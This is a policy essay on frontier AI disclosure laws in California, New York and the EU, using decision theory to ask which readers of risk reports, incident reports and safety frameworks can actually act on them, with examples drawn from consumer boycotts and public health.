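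The penalty for breaking a framework makes the framework an enforceable promise. A company that promises to withhold a model until a certain safeguard is ready breaks the law if it releases the model early. But the company writes the promise and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can enforce the promise but has no power under SB 53 to decide that it was too weak, or to stop a release.

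This may change if California enacts proposals that Newsom's administration published in November 2026, because an incident report could then lead directly to an official decision about the model. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The proposals would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could not begin introducing bills until 7 December.

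### What the California Report expected

SB 53 grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the working group, which took comments from more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* (2025).

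The California Report expected greater transparency to advance accountability, competition and public trust, and the legislature repeated this in its findings. Each goal implies different readers. Competition on safety needs customers, investors or employees who prefer safer companies, while accountability needs someone who can penalize a careless company. Public trust is an attitude rather than a decision, and it is an odd goal for a safety law because an honest disclosure by a careless company should reduce trust in that company.

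The report drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which knew far more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Under its approach, companies would publish more about their safety practices and testing, and outsiders would verify what they published. Incident reports would reveal harms after release and help existing regulators modernise their powers. The findings in SB 53 mention using incident reports to monitor harms, but not to help regulators modernise their powers. They also omit third-party evaluation from the report's list of ways to increase transparency.

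*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Cuéllar, is clearer about the decision that disclosure is meant to inform. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they regulate AI too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On this account, the most important readers of companies' disclosures are legislators, who will use them to decide whether to regulate further.

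Legislators have the power to make that decision, but they make it slowly, so it offers little protection against a dangerous model that a company releases next month. SB 53 is also weak on the "verify" half of the approach, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the results behind a summary. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs stronger evaluation and must make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents.

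### New York's version

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies most of SB 53, including its narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the important differences are in who receives the disclosures.

In New York, the confidential documents go to DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay its running costs. DIGIT can write rules requiring more disclosure. It can also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, which California's law doesn't mention. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred.

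A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The RAISE Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as required information, though DIGIT can ask for more. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, but unlike a typical licensing law, the Act gives it no power to reject a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

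New York has also arranged for some experts to read companies' frameworks. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review them, The Paypers reports. The attorney general has created a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

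It is less clear what should follow if these experts find a framework inadequate. California's findings state that incident reports help the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities. The RAISE Act has a nearly identical sentence, except that the government will only "monitor effectively". In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the confidential reports with other states. This would give the reports more readers, but some might have no more power to act than DIGIT.

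### The European AI Office

In the European Union, the main reader is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Meta declined to sign the Code that month, but companies that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the Act.

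A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a Model Report. The Model Report must explain why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

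The AI Act also gives the Commission decisions to make. It can demand further information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

European law therefore requires developers to tell the public less than California's does, but gives officials more information and more power to act on it. Developers still don't need permission to release a model, and since the Model Report may arrive on the day of release, any decision to restrict the model will usually come afterwards.

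The table separates what the public can read from what only officials see. The European rows assume that the developer has signed the Code.

| Document | Who receives it | When | What the recipient may do | Does the law name a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Public: unspecified. Attorney general: sue | Only whether to sue |
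| Transparency report (California, New York) | Public | By release | Public: unspecified. Attorney general: sue | Only whether to sue |
| Summaries of framework and Model Report (EU) | Public | Where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Unspecified | No |
| Incident report (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Must review; may pass on | No |
| Incident report (New York) | DIGIT | Within 72 hours | Must review; may pass on | No |
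| Internal-use summary (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | Unspecified | No |
| Internal-use summary (New York) | DIGIT | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | May pass on | No |
| Ownership and contact statement (New York) | DIGIT | Before operating, then every two years | Fine for missing or false statements | Whether to fine |
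| Annual summary of incidents (California, New York) | Legislators and governor | From 2027 in California, 2028 in New York | Unspecified; can change the law | No |
| Full framework and Model Report (EU) | AI Office | Framework within five working days of completion; Model Report by release | Evaluate the model; require safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | Yes |
| Serious incident report (EU) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office: as above | Yes |

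Both American laws also require a company to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These authorities can act quickly, but the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so in most cases some harm will have happened first. Under the European Code, by contrast, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

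### The specification gap

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "specification gap" for the distance between a disclosure law's goal and the facts it makes companies disclose. The paper studies legal requirements about training data, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for a data summary. For each goal, it works out the least a company would have to disclose for someone to achieve that goal, then compares this with what the law requires.

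Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into two broad levels. In the first, a company describes its data, for example by listing the sources or stating whether they include personal information. In the second, it gives some access to the data, such as a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular document is included, a sample, or the whole dataset. They find that current rules on personal information require only descriptions. A woman worried about her medical records could learn that a dataset contains personal information, but she would need at least a yes-or-no answer to find out whether it contains her records. Lawmakers can address this by requiring more disclosure, or researchers can develop ways to verify a company's claims while revealing less of the data.

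The levels don't fit risk reports well. Someone with all of a dataset can in principle check whether it contains a particular book, but no collection of documents can settle how likely a catastrophe is. Even complete test results need interpretation, and some, such as a model's detailed answers about making a pathogen, would be dangerous to publish.

The method transfers because an assessor can start from a decision and work back to the facts needed to make it. A legislator deciding whether AI-assisted biological weapons call for a new law may need only short summaries from several developers, all reporting that their models have become more capable in this area. An official deciding whether one model's safeguards are adequate needs the test methods and the failures, and probably access to the model. The summaries that SB 53 requires have far too little detail for this, while the European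 Model Report, together with the Commission's power to evaluate the model, comes considerably closer. An emergency planner deciding whether to warn hospitals or power companies needs notice before anyone is hurt, which the American incident reports mostly don't provide.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That fairly describes much of a safety framework, but it overlooks the transparency report, which must summarise actual results. The analysis is more convincing in finding that SB 53 requires a lot of disclosure but has no way to check whether readers understand it.

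Risk reports, like data summaries, are also hard to verify. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely check a description of training data by querying the finished model. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in a risk report once a model is public, but they can't test models that a company uses only internally, which are the models California's internal-use summaries cover.

Some of the goals in these laws are too vague for anyone to measure the gap between the disclosure required and the disclosure needed. One can work out what an official would need to know before withdrawing a model, but not the minimum disclosure needed for "public trust", because people may trust a company for reasons unrelated to its safety, and a company could increase that trust by disclosing less.

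## How to tell whether a reader has a decision

A law can name a recipient without giving that recipient anything to decide, as California's does with the summaries of internal use. So after identifying a disclosure's intended reader, an assessor's next step is to check whether that reader has a decision to make. The reader has one if they have at least two real options, the authority to take either, time before they commit, and a chance of learning something that would change their choice.

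An assessor can check by completing this sentence about a particular person: "By this date she will choose between A and B; she would choose A today, but B if the report contained X." If the assessor can't fill in the date, A, B or X, part of the decision is missing. B can be a modest change, such as a longer delay or a stricter safeguard. Ideally, the assessor writes the sentence before opening the report.

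### How a decision can be incomplete

Americans can look up who finances their politicians, but a voter who dislikes the incumbent's donors may have no other serious candidate to vote for. Fung points out in *Infotopia* (2013) that many congressional elections aren't competitive. An option also has to affect the risk in question. Someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic can move to another city, but the pandemic would probably reach her there too.

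Readers can lack authority even when the information is clear and they care a great deal about it. Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, retell the story of a village meeting in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where a charity presented test results for the local pupils. One father had kept his son out of the fields for five years so that he could go to school, and found out at the meeting that the boy, at 13, had learned nothing. He confronted the headmaster, who replied that the villagers were donkeys and so were their children. The father could still take his son out of the school, but he apparently had no power over how the headmaster ran it.

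A reader may be able to make one decision but not another, so the assessor has to check whether the reader can make the one that matters for the law's goal. California's attorney general can sue a developer but can't stop a release, so evidence that a model is dangerous matters to the attorney general only if it also suggests that the developer broke the law.

Information has to reach a reader before she commits to a choice, which may be well before she acts on it. Fung and colleagues give the example of home buyers, who need information before they sign a contract rather than before they move in. Plant-closing notices came too late by this standard, and there are few documented cases of an employer changing its mind after workers or unions received one. An AI company may also be committed to a release weeks before launch, for instance because it has promised the model to customers. A report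 published on launch day would then be too late to affect the decision to release.

Timing also restricts what the information can be about. Nobody can observe the result of a decision before making it, as *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes, so an official can't wait to see whether a model causes a disaster before deciding whether to release it. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) offers a way around this problem, using the example of smoking. A woman deciding whether to smoke can't yet find out whether smoking has given her lung cancer, but she could in principle find out how her body would respond to smoke, because that doesn't depend on her decision. Tests before release similarly measure what a model can already do, but not what people will do with it.

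Finally, a reader may have options, authority and time but receive information that can't change her mind. The safety sheets for workplace chemicals didn't let workers compare the size of different risks, so a worker who could choose between two solvents might still not know which to avoid. People looking for a job couldn't use the sheets because employers kept them inside the workplace. Even the result of a good test won't change the mind of an official who is determined to approve every release.

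### What a signal is worth

Decision theory has a standard measure of how much a piece of information could improve a choice. The value of information is the result a person can expect if she chooses after seeing a signal, minus the result she can expect from her best choice without it:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U | a, s] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here *s* is a signal she might receive, P(*s*) is its probability, *a* is an action open to her, and E[U] is the expected result, meaning the probability-weighted average of all possible results. The first term is the expected result if she sees the signal and then takes the best action for it, averaged over all possible signals. The second is the expected result of the single action that is best when she has no signal.

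*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) traces this definition to Howard's work in 1966. Its simplest example amounts to guessing a coin toss for a prize of 1. Someone who can't see the coin wins 0.5 on average, while someone who sees it first always wins 1, so seeing the coin is worth the difference, 0.5.

The value is zero if the same action is best whatever the signal turns out to be. It can't be negative for a reader who understands the signal, because she can ignore it. But real readers sometimes misunderstand, like the journalists who treated pounds of pollution as a measure of danger, so the formula gives a disclosure's value only to a reader who understands it.

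As an invented example, suppose an AI model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cause society a loss of 100 units. An official can delay the release. Delay causes a loss of 5 units whether or not the model is dangerous, but it gives the developer time to fix any danger and so prevents the loss of 100. Without further information, the official compares an expected loss of 2 units from release (2 per cent of 100) with a certain loss of 5 from delay, and allows the release. She would order a delay only if the chance of danger were above 5 per cent.

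Now suppose that before deciding, she sees the result of a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 safe models. A flagged model therefore has a 16 in 65 chance of being dangerous, or about 25 per cent. That is well above her threshold, so she orders a delay if the test flags the model.

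| Test result | How often | Chance that the model is dangerous | Her best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6.5% | 24.6% | Delay | 5 |
| No flag | 93.5% | 0.4% | Release | 0.4 |

If we weight each test result by how often it occurs, her expected loss is about 0.7, down from 2 without the test. The test is therefore worth about 1.3, compared with 1.9 for a perfect test, even though about three quarters of its flags are false alarms.

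The same test can be worthless to someone with different losses at stake. If a delay meant a loss of 30 units, the official would order one only if the chance of danger were at least 30 per cent, and even a flag wouldn't raise her estimate that high. Or suppose the developer decides, and would bear the full loss from a delay but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. It would then weigh 5 units against 10, and delay only if the chance of danger were above 50 per cent. The developer and the official can agree about what the test shows and still choose differently, which is one reason to send the result to somebody who takes the whole loss into account.

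A resident who can't affect the release gains nothing from reading the test result herself, like a player in the coin game who receives the same prize whatever she guesses. She may still be in as much danger as anybody, and she benefits if the official reads the result.

The value of information depends on when it arrives as well as what it contains. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes this value as the difference between two decision models that are identical except for whether the observation comes before or after the decision. If the official sees the flag the day after an irreversible release, the same information is worth nothing to her. If she can still withdraw the AI model, the information keeps some of its value, depending on how much harm has already happened.

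The method can rule out some readers without any numbers. This is useful because nobody knows the real numbers for catastrophic AI risk, and an assessor who reported a value of 1.3 for an actual document would be claiming false precision. Van Merwijk and colleagues study diagrams in which arrows show what influences what, and they note that such diagrams allow qualitative judgements even when the exact relationships are unknown. Information is valuable only if the reader's decision influences an outcome she cares about and the information tells her something about that outcome that she doesn't already know. If either connection is missing, the value is zero whatever the probabilities are. If both are present, the information might be valuable, though it could still be too weak to change a particular choice.

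The formula also leaves out the effort of reading. A two-hundred-page report is worth reading only if the likely improvement in the reader's choice justifies that effort. Fung and colleagues argue that information becomes embedded when people think the benefits of collecting and using it clearly outweigh the costs. They expect investors making important decisions about retirement savings to pay experts or work through technical data, which few people would do for a packet of biscuits. An official with the power to delay a dangerous model has good reason to read the whole report, while the resident has very little.

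### When every report is reassuring

Suppose developers describe every model as "low risk", whether or not it is dangerous. The official reads the report and still thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of danger, because she would have read the same words either way. She approves the release, as she would have without the report, so the report's value is zero. She has options, authority and time, but no information that could reverse her choice.

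A report can also be slightly informative and still worthless. If the test flagged only 10 per cent of dangerous models, along with the same 5 per cent of safe ones, a flag would raise the chance of danger from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. That is still below the official's 5 per cent threshold, so she would approve the release. With the other numbers unchanged, the test has to flag at least 13 per cent of dangerous models before it can affect her decision.

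Reports can still be useful even though they have all been reassuring so far. Most models in the example are safe, so even the good test gives a clean result more than nine times out of ten. If twenty developers each tested one such model, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them got a flag. An unbroken run of clean reports is therefore quite likely even if every developer tests thoroughly, although it is also what one would expect from lax testing.

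The assessor has to ask what the developer would have published if the model had been dangerous. The developer could help by showing that its test catches a model deliberately made dangerous, or by stating in advance which results would lead it to delay a release. Without something like this, the words "low risk" give a reader little reason to change her mind, even if they are true.

### Can disclosure work through individual choices?

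The resident in the example raises a wider doubt about disclosing AI risk to the public. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Disclosure lowers catastrophic risk only if somebody acts differently because of it.
2. People act differently because of a disclosure only if they have a choice that the information bears on.
3. Individuals exposed to catastrophic AI risk mostly have no such choice.
4. So their individual choices in response to disclosure will not lower the risk.

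This conclusion applies only to what people can achieve individually. Disclosure might still work through officials, organisations or the public acting together.

Fung accepts something close to the first premise. One of his principles in *Infotopia* is that information should be "actionable", and he writes that information can't serve its purpose if it fails to change the decisions of its audiences "or its targets". Targets matter because a developer may become more careful when it expects a reaction, before any reader acts. The premise is therefore false if "somebody" means only readers, but very hard to deny if it includes the developer. The premise also sets no deadline. A report that nobody acts on this year might influence a law several years later, so an early lack of reaction is only weak evidence that a disclosure has failed.

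The second premise is nearly true by definition, but it is easy to apply too narrowly. A resident with no say over a release may later have a say over the people who allowed it. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats people who design and use decision-making algorithms, such as software that screens job applicants, as agents of the public. These agents may pursue their own interests, and disclosure helps the public supervise them. The same reasoning applies to an official who decides on AI model releases. If she approved a release despite seeing a flag, voters could punish the government that appointed her.

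The official needs to know how dangerous the model is, while a voter supervising her needs to know what she knew and what she did about it. A developer's risk report can show the voter, at best, what the official knew. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that different audiences need different facts, so a law doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An election after a catastrophe can't undo it, so supervision by voters reduces the risk mainly if the official thinks about them while she is still deciding.

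Collective action is a more serious problem for anyone who measures the value of information one reader at a time. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015) explain in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* that whether someone joins a strike or a protest depends on whether she thinks others will join too. Suppose the official will ignore a flag unless 200 residents object. One letter achieves nothing, so each resident may reasonably decide not to write. If the developer sends the result privately to a thousand residents, each learns about the danger but not whether anyone else knows. If a newspaper prints it, they all know that the others have seen it, and 200 letters become much more likely.

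In this example the report is worth nothing to any resident acting alone, but it could be worth a lot to all of them acting together. An assessor who added up its value to each resident would wrongly conclude that it was worth nothing to the group. Hollyer and colleagues studied the release of economic data by autocratic governments, which differs greatly from an AI company's risk report, but their point about beliefs is general. It is a reason to publish facts openly even when no single member of the public can use them.

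The third premise is empirical, and the clearest evidence against it comes from public services in poor countries. Researchers in Uganda gave communities score cards that compared their local health services with those elsewhere and with government benchmarks. Residents and health workers then met and agreed on a plan. Kosack and Fung report that a year later, deaths among children under five were 33 per cent lower than in communities without score cards, at a cost of about $3 per household. Staff were absent less often and waiting times were shorter. The residents had put pressure on their existing providers, without needing to switch to others.

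That is a remarkable effect for some score cards and meetings, but other programmes of this kind have had no effect or have made officials harder to hold to account. Kosack and Fung try to explain the difference by sorting cases into five "worlds". In the easiest, people can switch to a better provider. Where they can't, they can deal with the provider directly, which may be willing to improve or may have to be forced, or they can go through politicians and officials, who may also be willing or unwilling. In the hardest world, everybody is unwilling. Sixteen experiments largely fit this scheme, but Kosack and Fung devised it to make sense of a mixed record, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

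Catastrophic AI risk isn't in the easiest world, because switching to another company's model offers almost no protection. The Ugandan route also looks difficult. Villagers could see whether the nurse had turned up and discuss it with her in person, but people exposed to AI risk can't see whether a developer has improved its safeguards, and most will never meet anyone who works there. That leaves the longer route through officials, which ordinary people can rarely use alone. The third premise therefore seems right for individuals, even if many of them tell surveys they are worried.

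Fung reaches a similar view about risks that spread well beyond a company's customers, such as pollution and financial crises. He expects individuals to use information about the products they buy, but he expects organisations to be the main users of information about these wider risks, because each person in the large group harmed has little motive to act. Such organisations take time to build. He attributes the success of America's toxic pollution reports partly to an environmental movement that had been growing for two decades before the first figures came out. Writing in 2013, he could find no comparable movement for financial risk.

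The argument therefore holds as a claim about individual choices, but it doesn't justify keeping risk reports from the public. If an assessor thinks a disclosure will work through public pressure, the sentence about who will choose between A and B has to name a group. The group needs some way to influence a developer or an official before the commitment, and its members need reason to believe that others will act too. An assessor can check a sentence like "This group will decide by March whether to campaign for a delay, and it will campaign if the report shows that the safeguards failed" more easily than "The public will hold developers to account", which omits nearly all of these details.

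## People and organisations exposed to the risk

Nearly everyone is exposed to catastrophic AI risk, including people who have never used a chatbot. A diner can avoid a dirty kitchen by eating elsewhere, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription after reading a risk report loses a useful product and is still exposed to any pandemic or cyberattack the model helps cause.

Users can do something about the privacy risks of AI products, such as changing their settings, but they have no equivalent setting for catastrophic risk from the same products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that nearly all were concerned about privacy. Whether they acted to protect it depended on how much they knew about companies' data policies, rather than on how concerned they were. This doesn't prove that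 the knowledge caused the action, since people who already plan to change their settings may be more likely to look up the policy. But it is roughly what targeted transparency theory predicts when readers have a decision to make.

### What users want to know

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked 400 people what they want to know about generative AI and how much of it they can already find. The respondents were 250 ordinary users ("end-users" in the study), 94 builders who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers who work on AI regulation or advise on it.

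| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current transparency reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance given to 13 kinds of information (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who say the information is available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Know of system cards or have used them | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Smith and colleagues recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through professional networks. Nearly a third lived in South Africa, and about two thirds were under 35. The percentages therefore describe these respondents better than they describe any country's public. The researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts and most of the end-users through Prolific, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

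End-users, policymakers and builders all wanted accurate answers and protection for their personal information. End-users cared more than the other two groups about seeing the sources behind an answer. Policymakers cared more about training data, effects on society and independent audits, and builders cared more than end-users about statements of what a system should not be used for. The largest shortfall for end-users was in confidence labels, which would show the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct.

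The groups differed much more over what information they thought was available. System cards are public, but fewer than a third of end-users had heard of them, so for most end-users the action cycle stopped at publication. About 30 per cent of all respondents couldn't say whether the AI tool they used had undergone an independent audit.

Smith and colleagues also gave people imaginary situations, and these results are more relevant to decisions. Everyone first judged a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole. End-users then asked a chatbot about a headache, and the share who chose limits on use as one of the three most useful kinds of information rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Only 4 per cent chose an independent audit. Builders instead chose between AI models for a product, and the share who wanted at least one piece of information about how a model was built or overseen,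 such as an audit or details of the training data, rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

Policymakers, who were again checking a chatbot's answer, showed no such shift. This suggests people ask about the company behind a model when they have to choose between models. The evidence is weak because only builders faced that choice and no single item about the company became significantly more popular.

The survey measures what people feel they need and does not show anyone changing a real decision. It is also mostly about everyday use, so a developer could satisfy many of these end-users by adding citations and confidence labels to its chatbot, without making a catastrophe any less likely. The 28 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence about whether risk reports are useful to the public.

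### When users leave

Users who dislike a company's conduct can easily go elsewhere. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in technology-focused online communities and found that 82 per cent of active users had used at least two AI assistants in the past six months. They asked about nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including the quality of its answers, discounts and content policy. The company's safety record was not among them, so the results don't show whether users care about it.

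Some users left ChatGPT over OpenAI's conduct in early 2026. A group of young activists launched a boycott called QuitGPT in late January. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, they objected to large donations that OpenAI's president and his wife had made to a fund supporting Donald Trump. They also objected to the American immigration enforcement agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. More than 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February. A software developer in Singapore, already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding, finally cancelled because of the donations.

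A much larger wave followed at the end of February. Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, wanted a guarantee that the US military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI had agreed its own deal (KTVU, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

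According to market data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), the number of Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day on 28 February. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

These figures make the movement look bigger than it was. A jump in daily uninstalls doesn't show what share of users left, and Lee also reports that ChatGPT had only about 2 per cent fewer daily American users than the week before. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, but KTVU explains that this counted people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In June, ChatGPT was still the main assistant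 for 58 per cent of the American users in Zou's survey, and Claude for 7 per cent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the deal but admitted that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI*. So the boycott got as far as the fifth step of the action cycle, where the discloser, in this case OpenAI, perceives the reaction.

The QuitGPT campaign began in response to news, not a risk report. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* lists the reasons given on the campaign's website: the military contract, the donations, the immigration agency's tool and an allegation that OpenAI was spending $50 million to oppose state AI regulation. The last reason comes closest to catastrophic risk, but it concerns lobbying rather than anything in a system card.

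The news was also unusually easy to use. Two companies had given different answers to the same customer in the same week, and anyone who preferred Anthropic's answer could download its app in a minute. Risk reports rarely allow such a comparison, because each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. A report might have a similar effect if it showed that one company had released a model after a test result that made its rival delay, and a journalist put that in a headline.

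Users have had more success opposing changes they felt directly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, then brought it back for paying users after a backlash (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). The protesters complained that OpenAI had disrupted work they had built around GPT-4o and that its replacement was less creative (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). They didn't need a disclosure to notice these changes. But they weren't asking for more caution, and there is no general reason to expect that what users demand will make a model safer.

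### Campaigns and votes

Kosack and Fung describe boycotters as citizens acting through the market. In the 1960s, American farm workers' unions put a black eagle on boxes of union-picked grapes so that sympathetic shoppers could tell them from the grapes under boycott. These shoppers wanted to support the workers, not to find better grapes. QuitGPT's organisers similarly wanted to put pressure on OpenAI and, through it, on Trump, whether or not quitting made anyone's own chatbot safer.

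Campaigns can also work through officials. In one experiment that Kosack and Fung review, newspapers in Uganda told communities how much money their schools were entitled to and how much had arrived. Afterwards, less money went missing and test scores improved. Of the schools that hadn't received their full grant, 47 per cent complained to someone who could act or pass the complaint on. Readers knew what the government had promised and how far it had fallen short, and many knew where to complain.

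A campaign about AI risk could use the same kind of information. A safety framework contains promises, and a system card may show whether the company kept them. "The company said it would run this test before release, and it didn't" is much easier to act on than "the model is dangerous", which experts may dispute for years. Kosack and Fung found a similar pattern in public services. Information about what providers put in, such as whether teachers turned up, usually led to improvements. Information about results, such as test scores, mostly didn't, except where parents could choose another school. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 16 experiments.

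A campaign's success also depends on who is willing to listen. All three experiments in which citizens could turn to sympathetic officials succeeded, compared with six of the ten in which they had to pressure reluctant providers directly. In the only experiment where everybody was reluctant, nurses in India had to stamp the time so that officials could dock their pay for absence. This worked for a few months, until local administrators started allowing the nurses more and more "exempt" days. Kosack and Fung also mention a project that encouraged citizens to go to officials, but they did not go.

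A system card published too late to help a campaign delay one model may still influence a bill or the next release. Voters have to wait for an election, and they need someone other than the developer to tell them which candidates voted to address the danger.

An intermediary can make disclosed information easier for exposed people to use, and the website Scorecard, which drew on toxic pollution reports, is a good example. *Toward Collaborative Transparency* describes how Bill Pease, a community organiser trained in toxicology, launched it in 1998 with two computing experts. Scorecard added information on how poisonous the chemicals were, mapped the official figures and ranked the polluters. Visitors could read about a factory and, in the same visit, email their representatives in Congress or the regulators to complain.

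Scorecard had faults that an AI version would probably share. It invited people to enter a postcode but gave them figures for the whole county. Its risk scores were controversial, partly because an environmental advocacy group ran the site for many years. Scores for AI developers would be even harder to defend because there is less agreement about what to measure. A site that only listed each company's promises and whether it had kept them would avoid some of these arguments and would probably be more useful to a campaign.

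### Organisations that can take precautions

Some of those exposed to the risk can reduce the harm themselves, most clearly in the case of cyberattacks. Software maintainers write fixes for flaws in their programs, and security teams at banks and other companies decide which fixes to install first and how soon. From April 2026, warnings about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were most useful to these maintainers and security teams, because they could fit the warnings into an existing routine.

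The sentence about a decision is easy to complete for a bank's security team: "By Friday the team will choose between installing an update now and waiting for next month's scheduled maintenance; it would wait, but would install now if the warning said that an AI model could turn this flaw into a working attack." The team has the authority and time to act, and both options affect the bank's own exposure. Such a warning could prevent a disaster without Anthropic changing anything, but *Full Disclosure*'s stricter definition would not count it as effective, so that definition is too narrow here.

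A general warning that a model is very good at finding software flaws might persuade a bank to hire more security staff or speed up all its updates, but a maintainer needs to know where a flaw is to fix it. Publishing the location before the fix is ready would also help attackers, so security researchers usually tell the maintainer privately first. The most useful facts about a model's hacking abilities may therefore never appear in its system card, and an assessor who looks only at public documents would miss them.

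A well-aimed warning can still fail if the people who receive it can't act on it. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software, and a model that finds flaws quickly could generate more reports than they can handle. A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and some run old equipment that they can't easily update. Researchers can judge the Mythos warnings by measuring whether maintainers and security teams fixed flaws sooner than they would have without the warnings.

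People and organisations exposed to biological risk have no real equivalent to a software update. If a hospital learns that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it still doesn't know which pathogen or when, and it can't vaccinate patients against a disease that doesn't exist yet. It could stock more masks and rehearse for an outbreak, but it already has reason to do both. Companies that make DNA to order could do more with a warning, because they can check orders for dangerous sequences and could tighten those checks. But they would need details that a developer can't safely publish, so this warning would also have to be private.

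Public health agencies have routines for spotting outbreaks, but these can fail, as they did with SARS. *Toward Collaborative Transparency* describes how villagers and health workers in southern China sent messages about a mysterious illness in late 2002, which private disease trackers picked up. The World Health Organization's rules allowed it to respond only to alerts from governments, and China's government denied there was a problem. By the time the organisation issued a global alert in March 2003, travellers were already infected. SARS reached thirty countries and killed 774 people. The member states later changed the rules so that the organisation could respond to messages from citizens.

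An agency that can act only on confirmed cases of disease would similarly have no authority to act on an AI developer's warning about a model until people were ill, even though it had the expertise.

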